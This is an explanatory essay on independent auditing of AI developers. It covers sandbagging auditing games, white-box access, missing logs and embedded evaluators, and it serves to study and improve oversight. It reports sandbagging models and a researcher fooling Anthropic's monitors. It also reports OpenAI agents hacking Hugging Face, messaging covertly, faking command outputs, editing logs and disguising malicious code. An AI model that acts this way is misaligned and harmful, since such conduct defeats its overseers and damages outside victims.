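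An auditor who switches the safeguards off can estimate what the model could do if they failed. The risk from the public product also depends on how often they fail. If the model without safeguards gives usable instructions in 40 percent of attempts and a filter stops 95 percent of those, an attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time. Someone who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so the risk may be substantial even if the filter rarely fails. For staff who use the model without the filter, the relevant result is the one without safeguards. A helpful-only version is also a slightly different model, and the auditor has to assume that its extra training did not alter its skill.

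An auditor can change the test instead of the model, for instance by replacing an obviously invented company with realistic files and messages. But realistic files may also make the task longer and harder, and a drop in performance would then be weak evidence about evaluation awareness. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to vary only what the model believes about a test. The model answers harmless data-analysis questions accompanied by a note claiming that good answers show an ability to falsify research. Researchers then fine-tune the model on documents that make the claim more credible and check whether its score falls. A lower score would show that the model is disposed to sandbag when it thinks a test is about dangerous abilities, but not that it sandbagged on any particular test in the past.

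### What an auditor should leave alone

An auditor must not change the part of the system that the conclusion is about. To test the claim that monitors catch misbehaving agents, the auditor may make an agent more evasive, but the monitors, their thresholds and the staff who answer the alarms must stay the same. The auditor also needs an untouched copy of the model to measure the effect of each change and to let another auditor repeat the work. The pass mark should be fixed before the results come in.

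Repairs are the developer's job. An auditor who corrects a faulty monitor on the spot destroys the evidence of how it worked during the period under review. The auditor would also be partly examining their own work in the next audit, which financial auditors call a self-review threat. Someone who designed a fix will tend to test it for the weaknesses they had in mind when they designed it, and has a reputation to lose if it fails.

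Criticism is hard to separate from design in practice. When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them for harmful tasks to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review this work over several weeks because, it said, few organizations outside the major laboratories could run such experiments. The assessors' recommendations led OpenAI to change the final procedure. That probably improved the estimate, but those assessors were no longer neutral judges of the method. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others, so readers could at least see how much the assessors had influenced the procedure. Goodfire may face the same difficulty, because its assignment at OpenAI includes debugging training runs as well as monitoring them. The safest arrangement is for the auditor to report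 the fault and the evidence, the developer to design the fix, and a different team to test it.

### Auditing games

It is hard to tell whether deeper access helps in auditing a real model, because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which one team prepares a model with a hidden behaviour and people who don't know what it is try to discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed objective. The teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Three found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

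Training data is outside-the-box access, though people often cite this experiment in favour of white-box access. The experiment suggests that documents and data can be as useful to an auditor as activations, so there is reason to ask for both. Only one of the four teams failed, so the result also cannot separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. A team of three or four auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The builders held a password that restored those two models' full ability, so the right answers were known. The auditors had the weights, the records of five capability tests and a small model known to be honest, for comparison. To win, they had to put the chance of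 sandbagging at 90 percent or more for each sandbagging model and at 50 percent or less for each of the other three, and to support every accusation with clear evidence.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the activations for deception, but could not train the models. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune on up to 16 worked examples per test. Nobody told them their results between the phases.

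| Model | Truth | Auditors' estimate without training | Auditors' estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At the end of the first phase, they wrote that they were confident in deploying only Cedar. Taylor and colleagues think the high estimates were probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confident accusations, but the direction of the errors is still striking. Yew was the honest comparison model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors expected a bigger model to perform better and took Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

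Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's errors looked like those of a weaker model. Prompting failed because innocent models also improved when the auditors changed the instructions, sometimes by adding irrelevant text. The probes did better, giving clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests and for no other model as consistently, but the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. Their caution was reasonable, because the probes also reacted to Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives.

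Fine-tuning on one correct answer from a test restored both sandbagging models' performance on that test. This method exposed Cedar during the game. Oak held back only on a set of hacking exercises, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on those. They trained it on other tests, saw no improvement that carried over, and wrongly became less suspicious. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Oak's true shortfall was only 13 points, so the size of the gain was a poor measure of how much ability the model had concealed.

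Models that were not sandbagging improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it. False alarms like this matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 sandbag, and a method flags 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. It will flag 18 sandbagging models and 196 others, so fewer than one in ten of the flagged models will be sandbagging.

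Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers remove possible sandbagging by training every model on the test, without first trying to identify which models are sandbagging. This helps an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do, but not one who has to report whether a model is deceiving its developer. The training also requires correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. The alternative is to reward the model for good attempts, but a model could defeat this by underperforming so consistently that it never makes any.

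The game had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those from an earlier trial round. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly and never reasoned about it in writing, as might happen if a malicious developer wanted to fool an evaluator. Models that have to work out for themselves when to underperform may be easier to catch, or they may adapt to the auditor's methods. The rules also stopped the auditors from comparing a model with the original it came from. In later analysis, Cedar's deception scores were significantly higher than its original's, so an auditor with access to checkpoints might have had better evidence.

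### A larger test, with AI auditors

In their 2026 benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. The benchmark contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

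With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best three tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. They used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts and made the target continue a plain text, write the user's side of a conversation or complete an answer that the tool had begun. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on those with the strongest training against confession. Steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent because false admissions led the agent to investigate behaviours that the target did not have.

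One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. The agent often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had produced. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and expect it to narrow as agents improve. A more capable agent or an experienced person might therefore get more from the same internals.

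Black-box methods did badly against sandbagging in one study but best in the benchmark, probably because the two studies tested for different things. Varied prompts are a good way to find a situation that reveals a hidden preference, but they may never reveal a hidden ability. Neither result supports relying on only one kind of access. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark cannot measure how often each tool would raise a false alarm. Its black-box tools also require more than a chat window, since the auditor has to control the format of the input and the start of the answer.

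### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, bases its argument on a model's awareness that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which an auditor who can only read outputs cannot correct for. In an experiment, Apollo edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 while the model worked. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An auditor who could not edit the chain of thought would have seen only the baseline rates of 13.2 and 24.5 percent.

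Anthropic found signs of unstated evaluation awareness in the activations of its model Mythos Preview 6.5 percent of the time, while the chain of thought showed evaluation awareness 0.8 percent of the time. Apollo therefore asks that outside evaluators get, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the activations, fine-tuning access and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer steers its models to suppress evaluation awareness during safety tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. They should also get any other access the developer's internal evaluators used, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary.

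This demand for parity with the developer's own tools is the most persuasive part. A developer that cites steering or probe results in its safety claims already treats such evidence as important, and an outside auditor without the same tools has to take those results on trust. Parity also limits the request to tools the developer has already built.

Other parts of Apollo's argument go further than the evidence. Apollo wants evaluators to assume that awareness always materially affects black-box results, but some studies have found little or no change in behaviour. It also argues that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in output. That may be true, but the builders in the sandbagging game were not allowed to train their models against probes, and Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training succeeded. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via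 structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research by Natarajan and others in which probes worked better on some models than others and transferred poorly between kinds of deception. The 6.5 percent figure for Mythos Preview depends on instruments like these, and nobody knows the correct figure to check it against.

### Developers' security objections

Developers have good-faith reasons to refuse this access. Output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers, and activations and gradients reveal more. An attacker could do serious harm with a helpful-only model, or with a record of which fine-tuning data defeated the safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell describe how an attacker might get in through the evaluator, by tricking staff into giving up a password or by finding an access key left in a public file. The most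 extreme threat on their scale is a state intelligence service breaking into the evaluation system to steal the weights.

Charnock and colleagues reply that an auditor can use most of these methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers, through an interface that records every operation and expires when the work ends. They think these measures, many of which are routine in other industries, can probably control the risks. They argue mainly by analogy, since deep outside access to closed models is too new to have a track record. Secure facilities and hardware could reduce the risk further. The objection is weak for milder forms of access, such as output probabilities and fine-tuning through an interface, because some developers have already offered them to outsiders.

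What evaluators remember is harder to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would make companies harder to compare and tie up some of the few people with the necessary skills.

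Developers may keep part of the system closed. The access that Anthropic gave METR excludes the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An auditor can fine-tune a model or train a probe through an interface without a full description of the model's design, but would need at least part of that description to trace how a particular behaviour arises inside the model.

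## What an auditor gains from records, logs and staff

An auditor can learn what a model is able to do and how it tends to behave by running and modifying it. To find out what the model did last month, and what the company's staff knew and decided at the time, the auditor needs documents, logs and people willing to talk.

### Claims that no test can settle

Here are four claims a developer might make, with the evidence an auditor would need for each.

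| Claim | Why testing the model is not enough | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not train the model on the test questions" | High scores can come from memorized answers or from real ability | Training data, code and records of training runs |
| "No internal agent exceeded its permissions in July" | A new run may go differently from those in July | Transcripts, network logs and incident reports |
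| "Our monitors were running throughout" | A monitor that works today may have been off in July | History of settings, alerts and outages |
| "We followed our own safety policy" | Staff made most of the decisions that the policy governs | Approvals, minutes, messages and interviews |

An auditor can test whether a model recites a test question word for word. If it does, it has probably seen the question in training, but a model that cannot recite the question may have seen it too.

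A developer's internal use of its models can also differ greatly from anything an outsider can test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the agents were working on hacking exercises without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions or automatic reviews that OpenAI applies to its products. Testing the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, would have revealed little about that setting. The other model, a research prototype, ran about 95 percent of the agents. The three outside investigators could not query the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they had to work out its behaviour from the records it left (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

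Training records can help an auditor work out why an agent misbehaved. METR proposed that investigators ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

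### Documents, logs and interviews

Documents give an auditor the rules, the design of the safeguards and the company's reasons for its decisions. An auditor needs to know what a policy was to check whether staff followed it. But documents often describe intentions, and practice may differ. The agents in the Hugging Face incident relied on a research paper about ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises they were attempting. They concluded from it that the scoring system would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so an auditor who trusted the paper would have made the same mistake.

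Logs record individual events, and an agent's transcript may include its chain of thought. This lets an auditor ask questions that nobody had in mind when the events happened. For example, the investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct around them. They found between three and six such agents, none of which alerted a human.

A log can also be wrong. Some agents learned to fake the output of their own commands, and the investigators found successful fakes in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All of those were small and obvious experiments, but a better fake would have been harder to find. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock, then checked their estimates by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Most were accurate to within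 about a minute, but in a wider test the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

Interviews help an auditor understand the records and decide where to look next. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why agents took on assignments from agents they had never encountered, but the investigators could not pursue the question because it was outside the agreed scope.

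People can mislead an auditor without lying, because each of them knows only part of what happened. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the agents' message board. If an auditor had interviewed only those leaders, the leaders could have sincerely denied that it existed. Staff may also protect a colleague or repeat the official account, especially when a manager is in the room, so auditors ask for private interviews.

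An auditor learns most by checking each kind of evidence against the others. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Logs could show that the alert went off and the run continued. An auditor would need the written policy to judge whether continuing was allowed, and would have to ask the staff why they gave that advice.

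### What four companies gave METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relied heavily on information that only the companies had. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to models, answers about their internal use of AI, and non-public information about the models' capabilities and the pace of progress. METR also received private reports of incidents and information about the models' architecture.

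The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR needed this assurance because it expected monitoring to work mainly by reading that reasoning. If training had only made the reasoning look clear, the reasoning might not have reflected how the model reached its answer. METR ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, but it had to take the companies' account of their training largely on trust.

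METR's own evidence included results on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, such as trying to hack METR's infrastructure. It also included the exercise in which a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's monitors. According to METR's progress report for March to June 2026, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that an agent would find such an attack very hard, because monitors can read its chain of thought.

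METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had more editorial freedom than under earlier arrangements, which required companies to approve some of its evaluation reports.

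Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing its departure. METR names four participants, and there is no evidence that a fifth withdrew, but a reader could not tell if one had. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave.

METR states at the top of its report that, except where noted, no company redacted information important to its conclusions. Other important information could still be missing. The companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that the report omitted, without a note, several interesting details supporting its main claims. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered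 neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced such choices, and that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR said it was not aware of any agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is reassuring only to the extent that the companies would have noticed such an action, recorded it and told METR. The finding also applies only to the assessment period, which ended on 16 March, so it doesn't cover the messages that OpenAI's agents began leaving for each other in May.

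### The records left out

A larger sample of the logs a developer supplies gives a more precise estimate of the incident rate, but only for those logs. If the developer supplies 10,000 logs, an auditor could read them all and find no incidents, even if there are 50 in logs the developer did not hand over.

The developer may have left records out in good faith. A system may delete old logs automatically, a crash may destroy the last hour of a run, or a team may keep its files somewhere unusual. Staff may search for relevant records using terms that are too narrow. Whatever the reason, the auditor needs evidence from outside the supplied records to find out how much is missing.

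An auditor can estimate how many incidents a company has missed using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch another batch. If a third of the later batch have marks, the ecologists estimate that they marked a third of all the fish.

Suppose the company has a list of 60 incidents. The auditor compiles a separate list of 30 from other sources, such as complaints from outsiders and a cloud provider's records, and finds that 20 of them are also on the company's list. The company therefore recorded two-thirds of the incidents that the auditor found independently. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, the total number N is given by:

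60/N = 20/30, so N = 60 × 30/20 = 90

The two lists together contain 70 different incidents (60 + 30 − 20), so about 20 of the estimated 90 are on neither list. With lists this short, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 72 to 106 for the total.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on the company's list is as likely as any other to be on the auditor's list. If they aren't independent, the estimate can be too high or too low.

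| How the lists are related | True total | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Conspicuous incidents tend to get onto both lists | 120 | 20 | 90 |
| The auditor's sources mainly report what the company left out | 90 | 12 | 150 |

If the same incidents tend to appear on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. This is the more likely error for AI incidents, because an agent that crashes a server gets noticed inside and outside the company, while one that quietly copies a file may go unnoticed by both. The estimate of 90 is then probably a minimum. If the auditor's list comes mostly from employees who report what the official system ignored, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Missing a match between differently worded entries for the same incident also makes the estimate too high. Both lists must cover the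 same period and use the same definition of an incident.

A good second list is often unavailable. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, said he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, The Indian Express).

### Three visits to OpenAI

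The Hugging Face investigators used a second source to discover that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed their actions or worked together, and whether the hacking exercises contributed to their behaviour.

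OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of how its staff responded to the warnings in May and June. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

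The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators first received about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and got about 200 more transcripts, plus the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most entries were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were.

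OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the authors of only three. OpenAI repeated the check more thoroughly and found the authors of six. It then tried about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the activity.

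OpenAI staff had compiled the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as the names of particular systems. Nobody has suggested that they meant to hide anything. But even if the investigators had read all the transcripts, they would not have known that most of the activity was outside them.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for the message board's name. Some were duplicates, and the combined collection came to about 1,300. The investigators tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, identified a likely author for six, and could not attribute the last one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The transcripts contained only slightly more than 90 percent of it, because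 some ended early or lost part of their contents when a system reset.

This check covers only activity on the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the investigators checked them against messages from the same board. An agent that took part in the attack without using the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the messages. The investigators found some communication elsewhere, which they believed was a small minority of the total.

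The additional transcripts changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. The investigators first learned on their third visit that agents had successfully faked command outputs, and they couldn't reconstruct the agents' large joint projects until then.

Many transcripts in the fuller collection ran to millions of tokens. AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI and producing well over a thousand pages. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators read selected passages and spot-checked the agents' conclusions, but often had to accept conclusions they could not verify. They did not have time to read much of what some searches produced.

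Wijk and colleagues describe several errors in the AI analysis that they caught late. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, an agent in the incident had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous".

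GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, which made it an awkward choice of analyst. The investigators noticed no lies in its work but were not confident they would have detected any. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, though he expects that to change with future models. An auditor could have another company's model analyse the same transcripts, so that one model's faults would be less likely to affect every result. But the developer would have to let a competitor's system process some of its most sensitive data, or find a secure way to run that system on its own computers.

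The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30 of these in the original wording. The published report opens with a statement, much like the one in the *Frontier Risk Report*, that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. The investigators stood by their conclusions but admitted that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

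### How to find missing records

The best evidence that a developer's records omit something comes from people the developer does not control. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. An auditor who had only OpenAI's incident list on 18 July could not have found the attack. Outside sources such as customers, suppliers and victims are useful for events that leave traces beyond the company, but they will rarely help with an agent that misbehaves entirely on internal systems.

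For internal events, a developer can keep a tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash, a short value calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Altering or deleting an old entry changes every hash after it. If the auditor receives the latest hash each evening, it can detect whether the developer later rewrites that day's log. Hashes would have helped with the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator permissions on systems running it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the entries but could not rule it out. A hash of the board's contents from 13 July would have let them check.

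A tamper-evident log does not reveal events that nobody recorded, and it preserves false entries, such as a faked command output, along with true ones. The agents being recorded therefore must not have access to the recording system. Some agents in the incident edited the logs they could find, but this did not affect the investigators' transcripts because a separate mechanism had produced them.

An auditor who can search records directly does not depend on the developer's choice of search terms. In the OpenAI investigation, searching for the board's name found a far more complete set of records than searching for a list of signs of the break-in. If the developer will not allow direct searches for security reasons, its staff can run the auditor's search while the auditor watches. The investigators did something similar when they worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine almost 19 million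 other entries in the same storage area and confirmed that these did not look like messages between agents. The auditor should at least receive the exact search terms, the number of results and a list of the systems searched. Even an unrestricted search covers only the systems that the auditor knows about.

Employees may know about missing logs or unlisted systems, and a confidential channel lets them tell the auditor without going through a manager. The team that noticed the message board in May, for example, could have alerted an auditor weeks before the attack. METR's approach to investigating incidents includes employee interviews, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is also investigating incidents at Anthropic. But Mother Jones reports that under the November agreements, OpenAI can in many cases choose which staff the assessors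 speak to. A confidential channel open to every employee would make that choice less important.

Employees will use a channel for reporting problems to the auditor only if they believe the auditor can protect their identity, and that protection is difficult when, for example, only three people knew about the problem. A report may also be mistaken or come from someone with a grievance, so the auditor should look for records that confirm it. If nobody reports anything, the company may have nothing to hide, or its staff may not trust the channel.

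## Employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators can search directly and talk openly with staff most easily when they work inside the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this kind of access on 12 September 2026, but the agreements they made over the next two months differ greatly in how much they give evaluators.

### Two pledges and five conditions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his promise in an essay that called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman replied that day that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes his pledge as "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Tom's Guide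 reported that Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists funding, the level of access and the reporting structure among the questions the promises left unanswered. "Employee-like" is also imprecise, because a recruiter and a senior safety researcher at the same company can have access to very different files.

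The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, proposed a stricter measure. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of METR, Transluce and FAR.AI. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes a payment depend on what they find. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
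2. Each developer embeds several organizations with expertise in different risks. They may publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and may do so only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
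4. The developer cannot retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. They need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees: the systems, data, tools and rooms open to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and candid one-to-one conversations. The only exceptions protect sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

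The fifth condition matters most for what an audit can establish, because an outsider who must request each item has to know that it exists, while a senior risk assessor can usually look around before deciding what to investigate. Some of the signatories lead organizations that would do this work, so they have an interest in generous terms. The letter treats embedding as an addition to other kinds of outside scrutiny, which it asks developers to keep expanding.

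### Bargaining over publication

In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the issue is hard to settle because what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, evaluators might discover that agents began hiding their mistakes after the company adopted a new training method. Describing the method would explain the finding to readers but also inform competitors. Without the description, readers would know that something went wrong but could not judge whether a proposed fix addresses the cause.

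METR published its own terms on 14 October in *Our approach to working with AI companies*, which it now lists as its principles for assessing developers. It proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

In a separate proposal that month on assessing the alignment of unreleased models, METR said that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, that includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. The word "ideally" leaves room for negotiation, whereas the Forum's letter treats such access as a minimum.

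A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Anthropic announced its terms the day after METR published its principles.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third, including METR, have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

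SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also at an early stage with Faculty, owned by Accenture, which has other commercial ties with Anthropic.

The publication rule affects how much readers can learn from a favourable review. If a company blocked every unfavourable review, all the published ones would be favourable, whatever the state of its models. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked anything. But unlike readers of METR's findings, readers of a first-tier review have to trust that Anthropic would have allowed a critical one to be published.

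Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with these evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Staff can therefore assume they are allowed to talk to the evaluators, who may hear about problems they would not have known to ask about.

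Three kinds of information are excluded:

- Customer data. The Forum's letter allows this exception too, though it keeps METR from seeing some of the evidence about how the models behave in customers' hands.
- Legally privileged information, such as confidential exchanges with lawyers. If a company's lawyers directed its inquiry into an incident, much of the analysis could fall under this heading.
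- Model architecture. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

Excluding architecture departs from the Forum's fifth condition, which exempts only the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic's worry is still reasonable. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information.

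To limit leaks further, Anthropic has the six work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see that work. As a result, METR's other specialists cannot check the evidence behind a surprising finding.

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far but cannot reveal what was redacted. In June, by contrast, OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

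The right to object helps readers only if METR is willing to use it against a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's critical November review of Anthropic's risk report suggests it will publish unwelcome findings. METR also told Reuters that its report on the embedded work would describe the scope, the access and other limitations.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the comparison to criticize the company. He said large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects the six people with employee-level access to spend most of their capacity keeping up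 with the volume of documents an employee faces. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard.

Krell's objection applies more to some conclusions than to others. Six people can disprove a broad claim by finding one serious counterexample, but they cannot support a claim that no serious incident happened anywhere in the company unless someone else's monitoring covers what they had no time to read. Which conclusions their report can support will depend partly on whether they state what they did not examine.

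### Four assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI set different terms for each of its four evaluators. ITPro quotes OpenAI's general statement that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The table combines accounts of the agreements from Mowshowitz and Mother Jones.

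| Evaluator | Assignment | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
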